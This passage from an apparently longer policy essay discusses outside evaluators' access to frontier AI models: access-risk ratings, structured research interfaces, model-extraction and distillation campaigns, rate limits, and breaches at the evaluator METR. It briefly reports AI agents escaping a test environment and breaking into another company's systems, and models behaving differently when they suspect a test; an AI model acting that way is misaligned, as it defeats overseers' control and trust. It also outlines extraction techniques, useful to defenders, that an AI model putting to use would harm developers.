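The model applies to AI only with changes. An evaluator normally gains nothing by defeating the company it inspects, so how much access is safe depends mainly on who might steal from or infiltrate the evaluator. The model fits better when rival governments check each other's AI programmes, for instance through monitoring built into chips. In both cases, the risk depends heavily on how much the information an inspector needs would also reveal the developer's secrets. An AI model's activations pose the same problem as Saddam's palaces, because they can expose hidden misbehaviour but also help someone reconstruct parts of the model.

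Coe and Vaynman also consider a neutral third party that reveals only whether a state is complying. This removes the conflict in principle, but both sides have to trust the monitor to report honestly and keep spies out. Coe and Vaynman cite the reported infiltration of UNSCOM as an example of how that can fail.

### Who can reach the weights

The argument for narrow access is strongest for a model's weights, because a thief needs to copy them only once. The standard account, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by the American think tank RAND, documents dozens of ways to attack them. Its recommendations include keeping copies on a small number of closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people authorised to reach them, and hardening the interfaces through which people use the model. It also recommends hiring outside experts to attack a company's defences, so even a policy of restricting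 access to the weights gives outsiders a role, though only in testing security and not the model's behaviour.

In February 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors combined with inadequate protection. Meta had chosen the recipients, but it had no way to recover a file that anyone could now download. The leak is good evidence against giving outsiders the weights, but much weaker evidence against the interfaces that Casper and colleagues prefer.

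Attackers can also exploit a trusted outsider's access by stealing its credentials. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen access tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer databases at Salesforce. The attackers used the tokens to copy large volumes of data. This case did not involve AI evaluation, but a developer that gives an evaluator a key to its systems similarly depends on the evaluator to keep that key safe.

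According to Hurel and colleagues, developers mainly fear leaks of intellectual property, reverse engineering and tampering. Similar fears about copying lead some companies to hide a model's raw chain of thought from ordinary customers. The study's ratings show roughly which kinds of access deserve the most caution. A "high" rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access.

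| What the evaluator can do | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| Query the model | Jailbreaks |
| Read its internals | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
| Change its internals | Manipulation; jailbreaks; harmful use; access that outlasts its purpose |
| Reach the computers that run it | Stolen credentials; access that outlasts its purpose |

These ratings can't support fine comparisons, because Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest of all. This includes fine-tuning, which Charnock and colleagues think leading companies could already offer.

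Evaluators could reduce the risk by fine-tuning a separate copy of the model in an isolated environment, as Hurel and colleagues recommend. A backdoor planted in that copy would not reach customers unless the developer deployed it. Theft would remain a concern, since a copy without safeguards is especially useful to criminals. Hurel and colleagues suggest guarding against theft by blocking file exports from the environment, screening evaluators' staff, reviewing recorded sessions and checking the evaluator's own security before granting access.

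Despite these risks, Hurel and colleagues reject a blanket restriction. They found some danger at every level of access, including ordinary querying, so refusing white-box access isn't enough to make a company safe. They also warn that a minor form of access can help an attacker reach a more valuable one. They recommend matching the protection to the particular test. Supporters of narrow access can therefore still defend a rule that an evaluator should show why a less powerful form of access would not answer the question.

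## The case for access designed to reveal only the answer

Even if evaluators have to justify each request, they still see everything the access covers. A third group of writers therefore wants access to reveal only the answer to the evaluator's question. Their standard example is a sniffer dog, which signals that a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is inside. In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal only whether a state is arming. The difficulty for AI is building an inspection method that reveals equally little.

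### From structured access to research interfaces

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, gave the first full account of the idea for AI. Researchers were then debating which models and code to publish. Shevlane pointed out that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use, so a developer can let people use the tool while keeping the information private. OpenAI was already doing this with GPT-3, which approved customers used through OpenAI's servers.

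Publishing only part of the information works badly. Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive replies from their chatbot DialoGPT released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could use the whole model, while those who didn't could get no text. A developer that offers a model through an interface can later close an account or withdraw a feature that proves dangerous.

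Shevlane suggested that an outside researcher could send the developer a program for analysing a model's internals, and the developer could run it and return the results. Trusted researchers might instead get deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a post from the British research centre GovAI, proposes special logins for such researchers. Shevlane left open how deep an analysis could go before it revealed too much about the model.

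In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) tried to specify the interface by reviewing published safety research and interviewing 12 researchers about the access they needed. Most evaluation work required little more than automated querying, preferably with fine-tuning. Interpretability research, which studies how a model's internals produce its behaviour, required almost full access to the model.

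The proposed "research API" would let sufficiently trusted researchers see logits, change how the model picks tokens and fine-tune it. They could also compare related models of different sizes, repeat experiments on old versions, and learn about the model's size and training data. It would not let them view or change weights or activations, because these are sensitive and the methods that use them were immature. The second reason has weakened since 2023, as Anthropic's work on the activations of Mythos Preview shows.

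Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to a model's activations can approximate its weights without much difficulty. One of their interviewees thought a tool could map where a computation happens inside a model without showing the numbers. Another replied, in effect, that any such map would reveal the number and size of the model's parts. Bucknall and Trager also accept that greater access necessarily enlarges the attack surface, so good design can reduce exposure but not remove it.

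### Sending the question to the model

The nonprofit OpenMined has built software for something close to Shevlane's first suggestion. Its *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* argues that most outsiders get no access to important AI systems, while the few who get access often get too much. Its *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* sets out a version of the method that Casper and colleagues describe, in which auditors first test their programs on mock material. The developer then reviews each program and either asks for changes or runs it on the real data and returns the results.

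According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025), the auditor learns nothing about the developer's systems except the answer. That is true only if the reviewer checks the auditor's program carefully, because a program that returns every activation reveals far more than one that returns a single average. OpenMined has tried PySyft on online platforms' recommender systems, which choose what users see (*Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*), but a frontier model's internals are a harder case.

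### How much access a question needs

Designing access around a question requires knowing what access the question needs. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, said there was very little evidence on this. They break each decision about access into who gets it, which part of the model to share, and what people may do with it. Too much access can release a dangerous model that nobody can recall, while too little can hold back safety research and concentrate power in a few companies.

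They also doubt that each step up in access brings a predictable amount of benefit and risk. The steps may not even be separate, since a user can sometimes extract information about one part of a model through another.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured some of the benefits of access. They trained small neural networks as auditors, then varied how much of a model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large the auditor itself was. The value of access depended heavily on the task.

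One task was to measure how differently a model treated two groups of people. Looking inside the model reduced the average error by 0.01 to 0.03. Asking more questions reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, if the auditing network was large enough to use the answers.

Another task was to catch a developer who secretly replaced the model's answer to one question with its answer to another. Auditors who saw only the answers scored about 0.5 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, however many questions they asked. Access to the model's raw scores and internal layers together improved the auditors' result by about 0.19. If a scheme returns only an answer, the auditor therefore also needs some way to tell that the answer is genuine.

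The last task, detecting lies told by four language models, best supports partial access. On the same scale, revealing the internal layer nearest the output raised auditors' scores by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Auditors with 100 transcripts and that one layer scored 0.92, slightly better than auditors with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. A developer could therefore reveal one layer, keep the rest private and lose very little of the test's value.

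But the detectors were much less accurate on kinds of lie they had not trained on. With full access they scored 0.99 on the kind they had trained on and 0.67 on others, and deeper access sometimes made them worse. The first two tasks also used tiny models with five inputs each. Goyal and colleagues give good grounds for matching access to the audit, but their results don't show what access an evaluator of a frontier model needs.

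### The mutual privacy problem

Evaluators have secrets too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the resulting problem using four sets of information:

- *P*<sub>M</sub>: what the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, such as weights and training methods.
- *R*<sub>E</sub>: what the evaluator needs from the owner.
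- *P*<sub>E</sub>: what the evaluator wants to hide from the owner, such as test questions and scoring methods.
- *R*<sub>M</sub>: what the owner needs from the evaluator.

A privacy problem exists if the evaluator needs something the owner wants to hide (*P*<sub>M</sub> and *R*<sub>E</sub> overlap), or the reverse (*P*<sub>E</sub> and *R*<sub>M</sub> overlap). If both pairs overlap, the problem is mutual. "Information" here includes assurances. An owner may have no interest in the test questions but still want proof that the evaluator is following the agreed rules. Watching the evaluator closely enough to get that proof could reveal the questions.

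Bucknall and colleagues compare a developer that knows the test questions with Volkswagen, which fitted cars with software that recognised the official emissions test from details such as speed and steering-wheel position. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, since it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the system throughout. For this reason, the creators of the ARC-AGI benchmark, a test of reasoning, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private one.

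Existing solutions mostly protect the developer. An evaluator using an interface run by the developer has to trust the developer's promise not to record its questions. OpenMined's review step requires auditors to show their code to the developer. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) also treats protection for evaluators as part of making remote tests secure.

Some conflicts are easy to solve. An evaluator needs to know that the version it tested is the one customers will get. An arbitrary identification number could confirm this without describing the model, provided that someone can verify the number. For harder cases, Bucknall and colleagues suggest cryptography, secure enclaves (hardware designed to keep its contents from the machine's operator) or a neutral intermediary who sees both sides' information.

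However, secrecy can make it harder for developers to help auditors. After reading METR's report on one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about the audit. Bucknall and colleagues accept this but would rather give evaluators more information about the model, even if the evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows.

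### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

The RUSI study by Hurel and colleagues is the fullest attempt to match safeguards to particular kinds of access. Between October and December 2025, 39 experts contributed to it through individual consultations and three online workshops. They included evaluators, security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies. Google supported the study, though RUSI states that the views in it are not necessarily Google's.

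The matrix rates kinds of access on seven risks and one outcome, harmful use of the model. The ratings below high are medium, where the access gives an attacker meaningful help, and low, where the help is indirect or limited. The table shows three kinds of access, with some of the controls the study recommends for each risk. A dash means the study gives no rating.

| Risk | Query the model | Read its internals | Change its internals | Recommended controls |
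|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium | Environments that block exports; recorded sessions; duty to destroy data |
| Rebuilding its capabilities from knowledge of how it was made | Low | Medium | – | Interface limited to the agreed task; review of query patterns |
| Manipulation | – | – | High | None listed separately |
| Jailbreaks | High | Medium | High | Isolated fine-tuning; short testing periods; disclosure agreements |
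| Harmful use | Medium | Medium | High | Vetting; prompt reports of dangerous capabilities |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | Security training; tools that detect data leaks |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium | Hardware security keys; monitoring for unusual activity |
| Access that outlasts its purpose | Medium | – | High | Automatic expiry; checklists for ending access |

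The ability to change a model's internals ranks as the riskiest form of access because it lets an attacker alter the model's behaviour directly. An attacker who can only query the model can still study which requests it refuses and look for ways round those refusals, or train an imitation on its answers. Someone who keeps an evaluator's account after the test can go on collecting information.

The study gives no rule for combining these expert judgements. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, changing internals scores highest, at 18. Querying scores 13, the same as access to training data and more than access to the model's settings (9). Yet Hurel and colleagues describe querying as one of the two least risky kinds of access overall.

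The matrix also puts reading selected activations and reading all the weights in the same row. A research interface is useful because it can allow access to selected activations without exposing all the weights, so the high rating for theft probably overstates the danger of a well-designed interface. The list of controls has no entry for manipulation, the most distinctive danger of letting outsiders change a model, although isolated fine-tuning would help.

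Hurel and colleagues call some of the threats hypothetical and say it is hard to tell which of them research or real incidents have confirmed. Many of their examples come from settings other than evaluation. To illustrate access that outlasts its purpose, they cite an Anthropic contractor that left a folder of training guidance open to anyone. That was a configuration mistake, and nobody has shown that an attacker used the folder.

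### What a narrow question can miss

An interface built to answer an agreed question makes it harder to notice problems that nobody thought to ask about. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of a private training dataset. An auditor who can only check whether it contains a particular text might find a copyright violation, but would struggle to discover unexpected kinds of harmful material. Researchers found hateful and abusive material in public datasets because they could explore them freely.

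Similar limits applied when three outside researchers investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could examine only seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Limits like these protect the secrets of the company under investigation, but they also let it influence what the public learns.

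Developers usually control the technology as well. In RUSI's list, the developer is responsible for every technical control, while responsibility for most of the procedures and contracts is shared. Some of these technical controls reduce the evaluator's privacy, since a developer that records sessions and reviews query patterns can learn a lot about the tests.

Shevlane anticipated the complaint that structured access gives developers too much power, and replied that governments could set rules for access or require a minimum level of access for outside researchers. Bucknall and colleagues note that without such rules, a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can refuse to proceed. But they add that a badly written law could seriously weaken the model's security.

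Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends an independently mediated programme. A mediator could stop the developer from choosing both the questions and the controls. But a mediator that saw everything would hold the developer's secrets and the evaluator's tests, which would give attackers good reason to target it.

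## How much of a model can be copied through an audit interface

Even an interface that only answers agreed questions reveals something about the model. With enough answers, an outsider can sometimes work out the model's parameters or train a good imitation of it. The number needed depends on how much information each answer contains, and evaluators tend to ask for the most informative outputs.

### Confidence scores and gradients

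*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) studied online services that let customers train small prediction models. The services returned a predicted category and a confidence score, such as 0.87. The researchers trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, then tried to copy them using only these outputs.

Some of these models used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. Each confidence score therefore gives one equation in which only the weights and the constant are unknown. A model with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 answers are normally enough to solve for them. Decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions, can't be recovered by solving simple equations. For these models, the exact score helped to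 show which branch a case had followed, and larger trees took more queries.

| Service | Type of model | Data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Census records | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey on steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

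Each copy matched the original on every input tested. BigML charged $0.10 to $5 per 1,000 queries, so the largest of these extractions would have cost at most about $20.

One defense against copying is to return the category without the score. Tramèr and colleagues found that this increased the number of queries needed by up to 100 times for some models, but they could still produce copies that matched the original on more than 99% of possible inputs.

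Gradients reveal more about a model than its outputs alone. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, studied gradients that show how a small change to each input would affect the output. Companies can use these to explain a decision, for instance by highlighting the parts of an image that mattered most. In a purely linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so one query reveals the whole model. For a similar one-layer image classifier with 784 inputs, one gradient query revealed as much as 784 queries that returned only outputs.

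Neural networks were harder to copy. Copying a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 95% accuracy took 10 gradient queries or 1,000 ordinary ones. A network of the same design for colour photographs took 100 gradient queries or 10,000 ordinary ones. For two larger image networks, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Averaging the gradients to produce a cleaner explanation gave almost no protection against copying. Gradients sometimes helped very little when the copy had a different design from the original.

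Evaluators would receive gradients at AL3, the deepest of Charnock and colleagues' three levels of access. These results support caution about that level, but they don't justify applying the hundredfold figure to a frontier model. The advantage had already shrunk to tenfold for image networks that are tiny by current standards. In addition, language models take tokens as input, and an attacker can't change a token by a small amount as it can a pixel's brightness.

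### The last layer of a production model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues were the first to recover exact information about a commercial language model's parameters through its ordinary paid interface (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). They had OpenAI's permission to extract parameters from its models and deleted the data afterwards.

Their method relies on how language models compute their final output. Before choosing the next token, a model represents the result of its computation as a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the width of its hidden layer. A final layer of weights converts this list into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

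Suppose a toy model has a width of two and a vocabulary of five tokens, and its final layer turns the hidden numbers *a* and *b* into the logits *a*, *b*, *a* + *b*, *a* − *b* and 2*a*.

| Hidden numbers | Logits the outsider sees |
|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, −1, 0 |
| 3, 2 | 3, 2, 5, 1, 6 |

The last row of logits is three times the first row plus twice the second. Every further answer will also be a weighted sum of the first two, so an outsider can conclude that there are two hidden numbers without seeing them. Similarly, a model of width *h* never gives more than *h* independent answers, however many logits each answer contains. When Carlini and colleagues tested this on Pythia, an open model with a width of 2,048, the number of independent answers stopped growing at 2,048.

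The outsider can also recover the final layer from the answers, but only up to a choice of coordinates. In the toy model, the hidden numbers could equally be *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, because a suitably adjusted final layer would produce the same logits. The researchers proved that, for models of the usual design, it is impossible to determine from the logits which coordinates the model uses.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
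|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The estimates are for extractions that the researchers chose not to carry out because they wanted to protect the weights.

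The final layer holds only a small share of a model's parameters, just under 2% in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA and about 0.4% in the 65-billion version. The researchers saw no obvious way to recover the earlier layers, because those layers apply nonlinear operations. What they found isn't enough to run a copy of GPT-3.5, and they saw no immediate practical consequences, though a model's width gives rivals a clue to its total size.

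The extraction used two interface features, log-probabilities and "logit bias", which makes chosen tokens more or less likely. Using both made the extraction about ten times cheaper than using logit bias alone. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive. Carlini's team suggests removing logit bias, refusing requests that combine it with log-probabilities, or adding noise to the model's output scores. Each has drawbacks for honest users. For example, some researchers need logit bias to control what a model writes, and noise makes the scores less useful.

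An evaluator with AL2 access would receive log-probabilities, and adding noise to them would spoil the precision that evaluators want. Judging by published work, though, the developer would risk exposing only one layer of the model and its width. It is reasonable to keep these from a competitor, but the risk of exposing them is a weak reason to refuse a serious evaluation.

### Copying behaviour by distillation

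An imitator can make a useful copy of a model without its original weights. The copy may only have to perform well on the tasks the imitator cares about, even if it would answer many other questions differently. Distillation produces this kind of copy from ordinary text outputs, so hiding log-probabilities does little to prevent it.

OpenAI renewed its accusations against DeepSeek in a memo to a US congressional committee in February 2026. OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of avoiding its defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). According to the memo, as quoted in The News, a Pakistani newspaper, accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through third-party services that disguised the source of the requests. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

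Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell it. Anthropic attributed the traffic partly by matching details of the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

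In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, Anthropic had attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba (Anthropic, 2026, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*). The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added.

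| Accused company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million | Not given separately |
| Moonshot | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Not given separately |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
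| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |

Some of this traffic came from the accused companies' own customers. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude, shown the customers Claude's replies and kept exchanges as training data. SenseTime instead bought transcripts from data vendors, which had obtained them from intermediary services between users and Claude.

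Other American companies have made similar accusations. Mahmood, a witness at a congressional hearing in April, named Google and xAI as well as Anthropic. The US government has backed these accusations. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) name six Chinese companies and describe distillation as the core of their AI development. The agencies believe that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

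Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. They quote Tian Feng, who formerly ran a research institute at SenseTime, as calling distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic named SenseTime three months later. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that the Chinese government has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

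Tian is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees that it is often legitimate. The dispute is about fake accounts and breached terms of service. Anthropic's evidence on these is detailed, but outsiders can't inspect the logs behind it. The company also has an interest in the outcome, since it supports export controls on advanced chips and cites the campaigns as a reason for them. The government's advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although neither came out until later in 2025. This discrepancy doesn't refute the general charge, but it makes the advisory less convincing as independent confirmation.

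The quality of the resulting copies is harder to establish. Anthropic reports that distillation gave significant gains in its own experiments, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it doesn't publish the numbers. A model trained this way could also gain dangerous biological or hacking skills from exchanges that hardly mention either subject, and it would not inherit Claude's safeguards. A White House memo by the science adviser Michael Kratsios made a more modest claim about quality. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, it warned that distilled products could appear to perform comparably on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. A copy can do well on such benchmarks and still be much worse at everything else.

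### Why developers hide chains of thought

A student model can learn much more from a chain of thought than from a final answer alone, because the chain of thought includes the steps that led to the answer. Similarly, it can learn more from a confidence score than from a category alone. According to Anthropic, Alibaba collected Claude's written reasoning and used it to train three versions of Qwen.

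Developers have responded to copying by showing customers less of their models' reasoning. Claude now gives a summary of it, which is less useful for training another model. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation that the model's reasoning depends on. It did so because attackers had used such edits to make Claude reveal its full reasoning.

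These measures have worked only partly. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract its reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Moonshot and DeepSeek also found a way to recover reasoning that Anthropic had withheld, and Anthropic is still strengthening its defences against this.

Evaluators with a contract may be largely unaffected, since a developer can make an exception for them. For example, OpenAI gave METR the raw chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol. The loss mainly affects academics, journalists and small auditors who test models through ordinary accounts.

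Outsiders who see only a summary of a model's reasoning lose some of the best available evidence about why it behaved as it did. A model may mention that it is probably in a test, and the experiment on OpenAI's o3 showed that such thoughts can change its behaviour considerably. A summary might leave that remark out without the reader knowing. Outsiders also can't check what a developer says about its own model's reasoning. The ban on editing earlier messages could also hinder honest experiments, such as changing the setting of a test halfway through to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

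Distillation may also explain why Hurel and colleagues put the raw chain of thought a level higher than Charnock and colleagues do. The higher level makes sense if developers fear copying most, while the lower one makes sense if they mainly want outsiders to find misbehaviour.

### Rate limits, query review and identity checks

Rate limits, which cap how many queries an account can make in a given time, seem a natural defence because an evaluation should need far fewer queries than an industrial copying campaign. Evaluators seldom publish their query counts, so the comparison is rough. For example, an evaluator that sets a model 500 tasks, runs each 20 times, and uses 40 exchanges per attempt would need 400,000 exchanges.

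Alibaba's campaign was nearly 400 times as large as this evaluation. But the evaluation would match the total Anthropic gives for Xiaomi and be more than twice the size of DeepSeek's campaign in the February disclosure. A limit on the total could therefore stop someone from using an evaluator's account to copy on Alibaba's scale, but not to run a smaller campaign aimed at a few valuable skills.

Per-account limits are much less effective against ordinary customers. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, an average of fewer than 860 per account. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. A cap of 1,000 exchanges per account per day would have allowed both averages, but it would have stretched the hypothetical evaluation, run from one account,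 to 400 days.

Lowering the cap on each account doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can use many accounts. Anthropic found a single proxy network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Even with a cap of 100 exchanges a day per account, such a network could make 2 million exchanges a day.

A developer could instead apply one limit to all users combined, but it would then have to track everyone's queries. Carlini and colleagues considered this as a defense against the recovery of a model's last layer and warned that pooling queries creates serious privacy risks. The limit also couldn't depend on the model's width without revealing the width.

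Rate limits work better on evaluators than on customers because the developer knows who the evaluators are. The developer can set one limit for an evaluator's whole organisation, which the evaluator can't easily evade by opening thousands of accounts, and can raise it when the evaluator explains why a test needs more.

Query review means looking for patterns across many requests. One request for careful data analysis looks innocent, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts are suspicious. Anthropic lists large volumes, repetitive structure and a focus on a few valuable skills as typical signs of distillation. The American agencies also advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance.

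Many honest evaluators look like distillers. They test a narrow skill with thousands of similar prompts, and an evaluator with a new account and one week to finish has good reason to use its full allowance at once. If the interface withholds log-probabilities, the evaluator also has to repeat each question many times, which makes it look even more like a distiller.

NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, to make the answers less useful for training. If a company does this, a researcher flagged by mistake would be testing deliberately altered answers without knowing it. Developers can exempt the evaluators they have contracts with, but not an independent academic they have never heard of.

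Review also requires the developer to keep the queries, at least for a while. OpenAI's zero-retention option for testers leaves less to review later. Anthropic says that researchers at state institutions avoided its controls partly by abusing such arrangements, although it was writing about biology, not distillation. An evaluator and a developer may therefore have to choose between hiding the test questions and being able to show afterwards that nobody used the account for copying.

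Identity checks address the problem of multiple accounts more directly. When Anthropic detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. It also tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation so it can act against the whole network. These checks make fake accounts more expensive, but proxy services also use keys stolen from real customers. The checks also don't stop intermediaries from saving and selling transcripts, because the accounts behind them may be genuine. Martindale describes this trade in transcripts as the harder problem.

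Stronger safeguards have had some effect. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills after Anthropic's protections degraded the results, and its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they thought were weaker.

### Extraction through evaluators' access

No published disclosure attributes an extraction to a third-party evaluator's access. The disclosed campaigns used ordinary accounts, cloud platforms, resellers, stolen customer keys and purchased transcripts. Carlini and colleagues also used features available to any paying customer at the time.

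The closest case is in Anthropic's February disclosure. The company tightened verification for educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, which it called the routes people most commonly exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Security research is a form of outside oversight, so impostors have evidently found it useful to pose as overseers. But Anthropic doesn't describe anyone using the deeper access meant for evaluators to extract a model.

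This is moderately good evidence that evaluators have not been an important route for copying models. Distillers want huge amounts of text, and they can get it through ordinary accounts with less scrutiny. Anthropic also saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. If attackers had been looking for ways around access restrictions, those stronger models would have been attractive targets.

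The evidence is weaker for small extractions. Developers found these campaigns largely because thousands of accounts behaved alike, and one trusted account copying a narrow skill would leave no such pattern. Few evaluators have had log-probabilities or internals to misuse, so their record is weak evidence of what would happen if AL2 or AL3 access became common. If someone stole an evaluator's key, the thief's queries could also look much like the evaluator's own to the developer.

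## Whether evaluators, their tools and their test environments are weak points

In March 2026, an attacker stole one of the evaluator METR's keys to publicly available models and used it for weeks before anyone noticed, consuming credits that METR values at about $600,000. METR disclosed the theft in August, together with the May campaign against its systems.

### METR's stolen key

A METR researcher was running AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) on a personal cloud server. The researcher managed them through a web page that was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw in the page's AI-written code silently switched the login off. For several days, anyone who found the page could use it. An attacker did, got an agent to reveal its key, and set up a way back into the server. METR suspects the attacker was searching new websites for hastily built AI tools that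 might hold keys.

METR did not notice the theft at first, even though it came to nearly $29,000 a day, because its own evaluations use huge numbers of tokens and its staff were used to strange errors when they tested unreleased models, including spurious warnings about rate limits. METR also received no bill, because the developer had given it the credits, and it could not set a spending limit on that kind of key. The developer apparently missed the theft too, since METR had to report it.

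The thief got free computing but no secrets, because METR keeps keys to public models separate from keys to unreleased ones and this researcher had no access to anything sensitive. The same mistake by a colleague testing an unreleased model would have been far more serious.

METR has since tightened its rules on storing credentials on outside machines, shortened the life of its credentials and added spending alerts where it can. Automatic expiry, which Hurel and colleagues recommend, would have helped here only if the key had been set to expire in less than three weeks.

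### METR's information barriers

METR assigns sensitive information to one of six confidentiality levels and labels its documents and chat channels to match. New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock conversations. METR warns them in its policy that a calendar entry shown on a meeting room's display can reveal a secret, and that even saying METR has no access to a model reveals information. For each evaluation, METR makes a secret copy of its analysis code that only the people working on that evaluation can open.

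These precautions address gossip and curiosity inside the organisation, but in May a bug in METR's public website for viewing test transcripts could have let outsiders read unpublished results. The website's database was supposed to contain results only from non-sensitive models, but by mistake it also held some output from sensitive ones.

An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it, and METR took the service offline and paid a reward. The attackers had probed the same service in passing. METR believes they never discovered the bug, because they would have had to exploit it, pick out the sensitive transcripts and download them without triggering an error message. Even if that is right, the bug left sensitive transcripts exposed, and METR missed it when it restored the service a few days after switching it off during its emergency shutdown.

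| METR's measure | March theft | May campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys for public and sensitive models | Limited the thief to public models | No known effect |
| Barriers around sensitive data | The researcher had no sensitive data to lose | Failed for some model output |
| Physical security keys and approved devices | Did not protect the researcher's own server | May have helped against phishing and stolen passwords |
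| Monitoring | Missed the theft for about three weeks | METR learned of the campaign from a tip-off |
| Codenames for unreleased models | No effect | Might have hidden which model the output came from |

METR's security measures had helped it get a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside auditor examines the design of an organisation's controls at a particular date. But the key was on a server outside those controls, and the sensitive output was in the wrong database. A developer choosing an evaluator therefore can't rely on this certification to rule out ordinary mistakes.

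### Evaluation platforms and shared software

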